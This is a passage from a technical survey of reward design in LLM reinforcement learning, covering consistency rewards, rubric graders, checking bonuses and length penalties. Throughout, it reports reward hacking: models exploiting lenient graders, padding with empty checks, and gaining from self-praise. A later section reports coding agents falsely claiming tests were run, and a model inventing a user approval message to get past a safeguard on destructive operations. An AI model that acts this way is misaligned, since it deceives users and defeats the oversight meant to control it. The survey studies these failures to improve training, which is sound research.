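Some methods skip grading and reward the model for being confident or for giving the same answer repeatedly. RLCR, by contrast, scores the model's stated confidence against an answer key.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed several such rewards. The simplest samples many answers to a problem and pays 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. If that answer has probability p, and the KL penalty has coefficient β, the best policy after one round of training gives it probability

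p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round thus multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% (this reference's calculation, assuming that each round reaches its optimum). The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right, so training helps if the model's initial preference is usually correct and otherwise reinforces its mistakes.

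He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding agreement worked as well as using the answer key, or better. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, a failure known as reward hacking. The researchers tried five rewards that didn't use the answer key, with many settings, and nearly all of them eventually failed. Even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 training steps. Rewards for high probability tended to produce very short outputs, and rewards for low uncertainty often produced repetitive padding.

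Training on one problem at a time made the mechanism easier to see. In 22 of 25 cases, the model became more confident in its first answer, right or wrong. Only three answers changed between right and wrong.

With these rewards, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. The model also stayed closer to its starting point on the small sets. Even training on 32 problems whose most common answers were almost all wrong still improved results on a separate competition test. So the method can help without the model's confidence being right on every training problem, but large-scale training seems to need a model whose confidence is usually justified.

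He and colleagues also tried having the model judge its own answers on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. The accuracy of these judgements fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, and then recovered, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. Finding an expression is hard but checking one takes only arithmetic, which probably explains why self-grading worked better here than in the case where the model collapsed into approving every answer.

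### Exploiting a grader that follows a rubric

Updates to the policy can't make a separate grader more lenient, but the policy can learn which mistakes the grader overlooks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference graders and were not used in training.

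Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit. They counted how many of these credits all three reference graders rejected:

| Subject and training grader | Agreement with reference graders | New credits rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
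| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the reference graders' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

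Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied a required point without stating it, or when it merely covered the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many.

Even accurate grading can reward worse responses if the rubric leaves something out. After training on medical questions with the strong grader, the reference graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including content, and under 9% for being correct or avoiding faults.

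The reference graders are language models too, and may share some of the training graders' errors. Each setting had only one training run. Still, the same pattern appeared with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### What a grader's mistakes teach about self-checking

A reward for self-checking has the same weaknesses, because the grader decides which self-assessments count as true. Suppose a model correctly detects a flaw in its proof, and the grader accepts a share f of flawed proofs. If the reward is 1 for agreeing with the grader and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 1 − f for admitting the flaw and f for denying it. Admitting the flaw therefore has the higher average reward only if f is below one half. The calculations in this part are this reference's own.

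GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the flawed proofs that Kong and colleagues collected, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. With GPT-5.5 as the grader, a prover would earn an average reward of 0.73 for admitting a flaw and 0.27 for denying it. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, it would earn more for denying the flaw (0.62) than for admitting it (0.38). These proofs were deliberately difficult cases, but a prover that trains against a grader will learn to produce more of the flaws that the grader misses.

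DeepSeekMath-V2's reward has the same weakness on any proof to which the grader wrongly gives full marks. A prover that does not report the proof's fatal flaw can earn the full 1.00, while one that reports it and scores the proof 0 gets at most 0.76. Meta-verification helps only if the meta-verifier detects the flaw that the grader missed.

Repeated grading reduces such mistakes. Kong and colleagues' grader rejected 77% of flawed proofs in a single pass, and requiring all eight passes to accept a proof raised the rejection rate to 85%. If the grader's errors were independent, eight passes would reject almost all flawed proofs, so some flaws must escape nearly every pass. Proofs that pass all 64 of DeepSeekMath-V2's checks could also contain such flaws, which is a good reason for mathematicians to grade the final results.

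A self-assessment can also influence the grader directly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a grader by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a response praised itself. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit this on both datasets. After training on medical questions, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bias. On the instruction-following dataset, the model learned the exploit only after about 480 steps, so a short trial run could have missed it.

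The experiment shows what happens if a grader favours self-praise, but it doesn't measure how common that bias is. DeepSeekMath-V2 is partly protected from this bias because its grader scores the proof separately from the prover's self-assessment.

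## Rewarding the act of checking, and the empty checks this can produce

A program can easily detect that a model has checked its work, but it can't easily determine whether the check helped. A checking bonus rewards visible signs of checking, regardless of what the check finds. These signs include a reflection tag, a phrase such as "let me verify", a call to a search tool or a test run. The bonus is meant to slow down a model that answers too quickly, but the model can also earn it with empty checks, which look like verification and have no influence on the answer.

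### How the bonus rewards empty checks

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each check earns 0.3 (the calculations in this part are this reference's own). The table compares three versions of the bonus:

| Rollout | Every check earns the bonus | Only if the answer is right | Only if right, and only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, five empty checks | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
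| Right, no checks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, one useful check | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Right, five empty checks | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

In the first version, a wrong answer with five empty checks gets more reward than a right answer with none. Giving the bonus only for right answers, usually called correctness gating, prevents this. But a right answer with five empty checks still gets 2.5 instead of 1, so adding empty checks to a right answer increases the reward more than correcting a wrong answer does. Limiting the bonus to one per rollout reduces the gain from empty checks to 0.3, but the one rewarded check can still be empty.

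Gating favours useful checks to some extent. A policy with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.60 on average without a check and 0.78 with an empty one. A useful check that raises the chance to 70% increases the average to 0.91. An empty check therefore earns more than half of the extra reward and is much easier to produce.

Making the bonus for checking smaller may not help under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 rollouts on a problem are correct and four of them contain a check. Those four get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the bonus is 0.3 or 0.03. Every advantage would be zero without the bonus, so the bonus is the whole training signal on problems that the policy always solves.

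### A search agent whose reward rose while its accuracy fell

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a model with 4 billion parameters that answers questions using a search tool. For this agent, checking means looking something up and basing the answer on the result. When only correctness earned a reward, the agent often answered from memory. Verma therefore combined five terms:

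| Term | Effect on the reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | adds 0 to 1 | overlap between the answer and the reference answer |
| Grounding | adds a limited amount | overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages |
| Cost | subtracts | number of tool calls and turns |
| Redundancy | subtracts | similar or repeated searches |
| Action validity | subtracts | malformed tool calls |

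The first version of the reward was a weighted sum:

R = F1 + w_g · grounding − w_c · cost − w_r · redundancy − w_a · invalid actions

Grounding is the weak point. It is meant to measure whether the agent used its evidence, but a wrong answer made of words from a retrieved passage can also score well.

At step 500, accuracy averaged about 26.8%. By step 1000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1302, with outputs so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1416. Accuracy had therefore started to fall at least 300 steps before the first collapse made the failure obvious.

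The log shows about one search at step 1000, and the reward penalized searches, so Verma's explanation that the agent learned to search a lot because this earned easy points doesn't fit. It seems more likely that the agent searched once and then put together an answer from the words it found.

The second version of the reward passes the other four terms through a gate:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (w_g · grounding − w_c · cost − w_r · redundancy − w_a · invalid actions)

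Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate F1 · σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.05 at an F1 of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. A wrong answer now gets no reward for looking well grounded. But the gate also switches off the penalties, so useless searches before a wrong answer are not penalized.

This gate wouldn't make an unlimited checking bonus safe. Five empty checks at 0.3 each would still add 1.10 to the reward for a fully correct answer (this reference's calculation). Verma's reward avoids the problem because it caps the grounding term and penalizes repeated searches.

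A smooth gate gives partial credit to answers that are nearly right. Verma prefers it to an on/off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward, so they don't benefit from this. If F1 is almost always zero on a task, the gate stays closed and the policy learns nothing from the other reward terms. Verma recommends starting such tasks with supervised training, partial credit or easier problems.

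The comparison runs support the gate less strongly than this history suggests. A run with the ungated sum did not collapse but did worse than the gated version, so gating may improve training without being what prevents collapse. A run with F1 alone did collapse, and Verma stopped it around step 600. In that run the agent made many redundant searches although nothing rewarded searching, so empty checks can appear without a checking bonus. The cost term should discourage them, but Verma paused the run without that term at about step 250, too early to tell whether it does.

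The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. Two later evaluations of the same gated model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Part of the original problem came from the turn limit rather than the reward. The agent had too few turns to finish questions that required several searches, which left no room for checking, so a bonus for checking couldn't help. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 points.

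### Keeping every wrong answer below every right one

A designer can also limit the total size of the extra terms. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A-RSI*, do this for models that answer questions about charts, tables and geometric figures. Programs generate the training questions and compute the answers. The reward is

R = correctness + λ_fmt · format + λ_stop · stopping

Correctness is 1 or 0, and so is format, which requires the answer to be in a box. Stopping is 0 if the response ends normally with a boxed answer and −1 if it doesn't. A right answer earns at least 1 − λ_stop, and a wrong one earns at most λ_fmt. The difference is therefore at least

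1 − λ_fmt − λ_stop

If the two coefficients add up to less than 1, no wrong answer can earn as much as a right one. The same rule applies to the total checking bonus. At 0.3 per check, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.9 if the bonus is limited to three checks, but it can earn 1.2 with a limit of four, and there is no maximum if the bonus is unlimited (this reference's calculation).

Liu, Li and colleagues tested the rule by writing seven versions of a response to each of 1,000 tasks and scoring them with the real reward functions. The right answer always scored higher than the wrong one. But proper formatting always raised the reward for a wrong answer, and so did ending the response normally.

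The rule doesn't constrain this ordering among wrong answers. If every rollout on a problem is wrong, the rewards within the group differ only in the extra terms, and GRPO scales those differences up to full size. With a checking bonus, the policy would learn to attach checks to wrong answers on the problems it can't solve. Gating prevents this by giving all wrong answers a bonus of zero, but it doesn't stop the policy from padding its answers with checks on problems where every answer is right.

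A model can also become more accurate without reasoning any better. In one A-RSI example, the untrained model went in circles on a chemistry question until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. The trained model gave the right answer after 1,759 tokens, although it still misread the spectrum in the question. The stopping term may or may not be why it learned to finish.

The guarantee also depends on the program that marks the answers. On 110 multiple-choice questions, A-RSI's marking program accepted answers that began with the right option even when they were ambiguous or continued with unrelated text. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this, since a stricter program changed only one score among 16,000 responses logged during training.

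### Measuring whether a check has any effect

To find out whether a check is empty, an experimenter can alter it and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, do this for each step of a model's reasoning:

1. They record the answer that the model reaches after its full reasoning.
2. They cut the reasoning off after the step they want to test, prompt for a final result and measure the model's probability of giving the recorded answer.
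3. They make small random changes to the numbers in that step and measure the probability again.
4. They repeat both measurements with altered numbers in all the earlier steps.

The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two differences, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| Check | Earlier steps intact: original → altered check | Earlier steps altered: original → altered check | Score |
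|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0 |
| Effective | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.255 |

The second pair of measurements matters most for checks. Altering a check changes little when the earlier reasoning is sound, because the model hardly needs the check, but when the earlier steps contain mistakes, a correct check can lead the model to correct the answer if the model uses it.

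Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no effect, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B met this definition, along with about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B. These figures cover all kinds of steps, and most of the low-scoring ones were intermediate calculations, though some were self-verification. The figures therefore don't measure how often checks are empty.

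A low score doesn't prove that a step is useless. The model may already be nearly certain of its answer, which leaves little room for the probability to change. The method also alters only numbers. It measures the answer immediately after the step, so it misses any effect on the reasoning that would have followed.

Two further experiments suggest that the score does capture something real. Removing the half of the steps with the lowest scores largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened solutions then kept its accuracy on MATH at 88% and cut the average length from 732 tokens to 488. That is a reduction of a third. (The paper gives it as 66%, which is roughly the share that remained.)

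The other experiment used cases where a check was correct but the model ignored it and followed earlier mistakes. The researchers shifted the model's internal activations on the check's tokens toward those typical of high-scoring steps. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. So an empty check can contain the information the model needs, and a bonus based on wording would reward it the same as a check the model uses.

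Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, studied the checking that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, often do after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning. Similarly, in SCR's pilot study, over 90% of revisions left correctness unchanged.

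The models could correct more of their wrong answers with different instructions. The researchers took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the reasoning off at that answer and prompted the model to reflect more fully by finding the cause of the failure, considering alternatives and adjusting its strategy. This corrected 43 of the answers.

That result probably overstates what better reflection can do in practice. All 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the prompt could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some early experiments on self-correction had the same flaw, because they used the answer key to decide which answers to revise. The model might also have gotten a few of the answers right by simply trying again.

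### Whether useful checking emerges without a bonus

The opposing view is that a checking bonus is unnecessary, because a model can learn to check from the final-answer reward alone. The usual example is DeepSeek-R1, which began to check and reconsider its work although no reward term was given for this. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites its "aha moment" as a case of self-reflection that developed spontaneously. The S2R experiments also support this view, since the policy rewarded only for its final answer caught more of its mistakes than the one also rewarded for correct verdicts.

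In theory, a final-answer reward should reinforce useful checks, because rollouts that contain them are right more often. An empty check doesn't influence the answer, so the expected reward is the same with or without it, and the updates to the check's tokens average out to zero (this argument is this reference's own). Empty checks can therefore survive training, so longer rollouts with more checks aren't evidence that the checks help.

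DeepSeek-R1 may have learned useful checking and empty checking at the same time. Chen, Wu and colleagues counted only changes made after the model first stated an answer, so their counts miss any mistakes it fixed before then. In one solution, the model found that part of a triangle supposedly had an area of 288 while the whole triangle's area was 81. It worked out that the coordinates in the problem were only for drawing the figure, and started again. The researchers describe such repairs as uncommon. They also found more effective self-monitoring in MiniMax-M2, a newer model, so the results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ may not hold for current models.

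The evidence for emergence is weaker when the model has to search for information. Verma's agent kept answering from memory under a correctness reward. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) reports that agents often stop too early and guess, and argues that over a long task a final-answer reward can't show which steps helped. *LongRLVR* (2026) describes a similar problem with questions about long documents, where a reward for the answer alone provides less signal for finding the right evidence as the task becomes more complex.

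A final-answer reward also can't teach checking on problems that the policy never solves, because every rollout gets the same reward. A checking bonus provides a signal on these problems, but it rewards any check, useful or not.

### Rewarding what a check changes

Some rewards depend on the result of a check rather than on whether the model performed one. LongRLVR adds a reward for identifying the relevant evidence in the document before answering, but gives none for just looking through the document. Models trained this way did substantially better than those trained with the answer reward alone.

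*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains a model to check images using meta-verification, which DeepSeekMath-V2 adopted as a remedy for graders that report nonexistent faults. It rewards the checker when its explanation identifies a real problem. Marking the fault with a box on the image worked better than describing it in words, particularly when the verdict and the explanation had separate training objectives. A box is probably harder to fake than a sentence because it has to mark a specific place.

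A simple version would reward an agent's check whenever the next action changes. That would discourage checks that have no effect, but the policy could collect the reward by changing its actions unnecessarily. A reward for finding and fixing an error has the same problem as correction bonuses, because the policy can introduce an error in order to fix it.

A safer design would measure how much each step changes the policy's chance of giving the right answer. *Lazy Agents* follows a related approach, with rewards for individual steps that depend on the agent's beliefs. Suppose a step earns the probability of the right answer after it, minus the probability before it (the numbers are this reference's own):

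| What happens | Probability of the right answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empty check | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0 |
| Useful check | 0.6 → 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Misleading check | 0.6 → 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Planted error, then a check that repairs it | 0.6 → 0.1 → 0.9 | −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3 |

Empty checks receive no reward, however many there are. Planting an error and then correcting it also gains nothing, as long as the step that introduced the error receives a negative reward to cancel the positive reward for the correction. If training rewarded only the checks, planting and correcting the error would gain 0.8.

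Zhao, Sun and colleagues suggest that their score could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The published score ignores the sign of the change, so a check that led the model to abandon a right answer would be rewarded as much as one that corrected a mistake. A training reward would need the signed version, measured against the answer key.

### Coding agents that report checks they didn't run

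A coding agent checks its work mainly by running tests, and its user often sees only the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that current rewards may favour working code and finished tasks, while the truth of the report is harder to measure. Its evidence comes from cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported, so it leaves out false claims that nobody questioned.

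If the agent writes its own tests, it could earn a bonus for running tests that can never fail, such as one that only checks whether 1 equals 1. One remedy is to reward a test only if it fails on a version of the program with a known bug and passes on a corrected version. Tests the agent didn't write can also be too weak. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that when a wrong solution passes the test suite, training reinforces the wrong behaviour, and it treats reward hacking as a special case of this problem.

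The strongest models also sometimes falsely claim to have checked their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 lists several examples from the company's own use. The model reported a software release as healthy without enough verification, said that it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't, and claimed that a test it never ran had found a security problem. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that Anthropic reviewed 886 internal sessions and found the model skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort.

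Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 on 500 requests to run code, read files or query databases when it had no tools to do so. The model avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had chosen requests on which an older model failed, so these figures don't show how often the models invent results in typical use. Anthropic relates the lower score to Mythos 5's general tendency to attempt an answer instead of declining, which also helped it answer more factual questions correctly.

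Mythos 5 did better on other tests. It detected the planted flaws in every data-analysis task, though it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to describe them as deliberate choices. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), another commentary on the card, Mythos 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic warns that its diligence tests are short and simple, while these failures are most likely in long tasks. That could explain why the model did well on these tests but still made false claims in real work.

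By September, Anthropic had a model that falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than previous models, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The card's key findings don't attribute the improvement to a particular change in training. They do report that some training environments for computer use accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that it also did this in environments outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty environments only from later training runs, so their removal can't explain the improvement in Mythos 5.1.

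The September card also describes an empty check. A system required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version of the same model, got past this requirement by inventing a message from the user. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The system checked for a statement of approval without confirming that it came from the user. A checking bonus has a similar flaw, because it rewards the model for saying that it checked, whether or not it did.

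Comparing a model's reports with a separate record is more reliable. In *Truthgate* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B had to repair programs whose tests contradicted each other, so no solution could pass them all. The surrounding system logged every file change and reran the original tests at the end. When told not to edit the tests and to say so if they couldn't all pass, the model reported failure in all 12 runs. Without the instruction to say so, it declared the task done in 4 of 12 runs, but disclosed the failing tests each time.

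These runs tested only instructions, but training could use the same kind of log to reward the agent when its report matches what happened. This would discourage false claims without encouraging more checking, because an agent could run no tests, say so, and still receive the full reward for its report.

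## The cost of a check, and when to answer without one

Checking an answer requires extra text or tool calls, which take time and money. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't account for this, so any check that makes a right answer even slightly more likely raises the policy's expected reward. If each check also reduces the reward, the policy can score higher on some questions by answering without one.

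Let p again be the chance that the model's answer is right, and let ρ and δ be the fix and break rates of a check with any revision that follows. If the check costs c in units of reward, it pays only when

(1 − p)ρ − pδ > c

or, solving for p, when

p < (ρ − c) / (ρ + δ)

With c = 0 this is the break-even point again. Take a careful checker with ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.02, and a charge of 0.05 (the calculations in this part are this reference's own):

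| Chance that the answer is right | Gain from checking | Gain after the charge | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.190 | +0.140 | check |
| 80% | 0.064 | +0.014 | check |
| 90% | 0.022 | −0.028 | answer now |

If checking carries no penalty, this model should check any answer whose estimated chance of being right is below 95%. A penalty of 0.05 per check lowers that threshold to 83%, and a penalty of 0.10 lowers it to 71%. Above 0.4, the model should never check, because even when an answer is certain to be wrong, a check fixes it only 40% of the time.

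### Ways to charge

The simplest way to penalize a check is to penalize every token. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual flat form, which subtracts β times the length from every rollout's reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes another common form, in which a right answer gets a reward of 1 − γ · length and a wrong one gets 0.

A flat penalty for checking and a penalty applied only to right answers differ most on hard problems. Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of being right, and a check corrects 4% of wrong answers but spoils 2% of right ones. The check adds 0.039 to the average reward, so a flat penalty of 0.05 outweighs the gain. If the same penalty applies only when the final answer is right, it lowers the average reward by 0.003, and the check is worth making.

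*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) goes further by multiplying the length penalty on a correct rollout by a power of the fraction of correct rollouts in the group, which reduces the penalty for long solutions on problems that the policy rarely solves. *APR* (2026) argues that penalties scaled to a problem's difficulty still can't distinguish redundant passages from necessary ones.

A designer can instead set a fixed penalty per check. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to answer questions about pictures, score their own answers and rethink those with low scores. Each rethink subtracts 0.05 from the reward. Raising the penalty reduced rethinking on all five benchmarks and mostly left accuracy unchanged, but at 0.10 the model sometimes stopped too early and accuracy fell slightly.

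This penalty may not teach the model when to rethink, though, because a separate supervised loss trains the scores and the reward applies only to the answer's tokens. The penalty therefore favours answers that pass the model's own scoring, whether or not they are right.

The penalty for a check can also depend on what the check achieved. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty, which it calls "rent", for each call to a visual tool. If the call was both needed and used, it removes the penalty and adds a capped bonus. Some useless calls will pass this test by chance. If 5% do, and each then earns 0.2, a penalty of 0.011 on the others is enough to make useless calls lower the reward on average (this reference's calculation).

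Before training, *LocalAgent* (2026) runs the model on each training sample with and without the output of a verification tool. During training, calling the tool earns a reward on samples that the untrained model got right only with the tool's output, and a small penalty on samples that it got right without it.

The penalty for a check should also depend on how the check is done. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a small 4-billion-parameter model checked a coding agent's steps about as well as the agent's own large model did, with almost no extra compute. A penalty that counted both models' tokens equally would penalize the small model's checks too heavily. Timing also mattered. The agent solved 76.6% of tasks when it was checked only as it was finishing (4% of all steps), compared with 75.0% when it was checked every five steps.

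The third approach is to reward stopping once the answer is settled. SCR's outputs were shorter partly because the solution ended after a "right" verdict. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing* penalizes correct rollouts that are longer than an efficient correct one from the same group. The penalty applies only to tokens beyond that length where the policy was unsure what to write next.

### How a length penalty removes useful checks

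Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, measured how a length reward affects reflection. They trained a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, adding a length reward to the reward for correctness. For correct rollouts, the length reward is 1 for the shortest in the group, 0 for the longest, and a proportional amount in between. Incorrect rollouts follow the same scale but earn at most 0.5.

Reflective words here are "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". A higher number in the last two columns means less reflection:

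| Training | Accuracy, five mathematics tests | Length | Tokens per reflective word, GSM8K | Tokens per reflective word, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 100% | 105 | 85 |
| Correctness only | 81.2% | 102% | 98 | 82 |
| Length reward | 76.9% | 57% | 814 | 99 |
| Length reward and shortened copies | 79.5% | 52% | 195 | 89 |
| Revised length reward and reflection reward | 82.1% | 72% | 142 | 86 |
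| Revised length reward, reflection reward and shortened copies | 80.7% | 64% | 151 | 90 |

With the length reward, the model nearly stopped reflecting on school arithmetic, and its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. On the much harder AIME, it kept reflecting and lost no accuracy. Deng and colleagues explain that the model has to reflect on hard problems to earn the correctness reward.

The way the reward measures length may also contribute, though this explanation is this reference's own. If the rollouts on an easy problem range from 300 to 500 tokens, a 100-token check lowers the reward by 0.5. If the rollouts on a hard problem range from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the same check lowers it by 0.02. The penalty is largest where solutions are short, and checking simple arithmetic never improves the odds of a correct answer enough to offset a penalty of 0.5.

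Deng and colleagues added two remedies. The reflection reward is

min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

where D is the density of reflective words in a rollout and D₀.₂ is the density that a fifth of the responses in the training data fall below. A rollout with half that density loses 0.5, and one above it loses nothing. Because the reward never rises above zero, a policy can't collect more by writing "wait" again and again. It still counts words, however, so an empty check satisfies it as well as a real one. The versions with this reward also stopped paying wrong answers for being short, so the table doesn't show how much the reflection reward did alone.

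The other remedy uses a second model to find where the right answer first appears in a rollout. Training cuts the rollout there, has the policy finish it, and puts both the original and the cut version in the group. The two share the same opening, so the difference in their rewards comes mainly from the text after the answer. If the cut version ends with a wrong answer, training discards it.

Length penalties often help at first and then do harm. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that shorter rollouts were more often correct early in training, but the relationship faded as training continued. A stronger penalty made both rollout length and training accuracy fall faster. In Deng and colleagues' run, accuracy began to fall after about 1,000 steps, once length had dropped below 70% of its starting value. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that predicts search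 queries, reports that continued pressure to shorten outputs eventually removed the reasoning altogether. A length penalty rewards a short output whether the request was obvious or the model guessed.

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward for wrong answers should include a length term. Qwen3-1.7B initially scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and averaged 5,553 tokens per output. In all three runs with such a term, accuracy and length eventually broke down. With a weight of only 0.01, accuracy fell from 89.2% after 200 steps to 65.8% after 1,200, by which point the average output had shrunk to 901 tokens. Of two runs that rewarded brevity only in right answers, one ended at 84.4% accuracy and the other also broke down.

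Five runs are weak evidence, although the pattern held across the other rewards they tried. The formula they print for the three runs also gives long wrong answers more reward than short wrong ones, but they assume the opposite in their explanation.

That explanation concerns GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every rollout in a group is wrong, this division magnifies small differences in length, just as it magnifies a small checking bonus. In a group of 16, the resulting advantage can't exceed 3.87 (this reference's calculation), although Lee and colleagues describe it as growing without limit. The problem is that a difference of a few tokens can produce as large an update as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The same happens when every rollout is right, which may be why rewarding brevity only in right answers wasn't always safe.

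Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, weakens the bonus for brevity whenever accuracy drops. It kept accuracy at 88.4% with 62% fewer tokens, but on the hardest problems accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. They didn't count checks, so it is unclear whether less checking explains the drop.

### Charging for reflection separately from length

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, did count reflection during length-penalised training. Their reward, ARLCP, gives a right answer

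1 − α₁ · (reflection charge) − α₂ · (length charge)

and a wrong answer 0. Each charge lies between 0 and 1 and compares the rollout with right ones. The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 0.2, so a right answer always earns at least 0.8. The weight on reflection is 0.05 for rollouts with up to 40 reflective words, 0.10 for up to 80 and 0.15 beyond that.

They avoided GRPO because of its sudden failures under length penalties, and used RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation. These are the results for a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

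| Charges | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | +1.4 points | −58.1% |
| Reflection only | +5.6 points | −29.6% |
| Both, equal fixed weights | +5.5 points | −47.5% |
| Both, adaptive weights | +5.8 points | −53.1% |

This model used reflective words less often as its accuracy rose, so it seems to have been reflecting more than was useful. The comparison has no baseline trained for correctness alone, and such training could account for part of every gain. Yu and colleagues also point out that wrong answers on AIME contain more reflection than right ones, but this doesn't show that reflection causes mistakes, because hard problems cause both. And since the penalty is based on counting reflective words, a policy can avoid it by checking its work without writing "wait".

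Without a penalty for checking, training tends to increase it. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) counted checking words before and after the right answer first appeared, and both counts rose during reinforcement learning. The increase after the answer is a little surprising, because a check that changes nothing adds no reward on average. The model may learn to check where it helps and then also check where it doesn't, because the same weights produce both behaviors.

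A length penalty does not necessarily stop a model from checking its work. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves, for a simplified search task, that a final-answer reward with a length penalty teaches a model to backtrack efficiently. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that training with an adaptive length penalty on mathematics alone also reduced redundant self-verification in science questions and programming.

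### How much checking is surplus

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps that four reasoning models wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Roughly a third of the steps were reflective. On Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks confirmed it.

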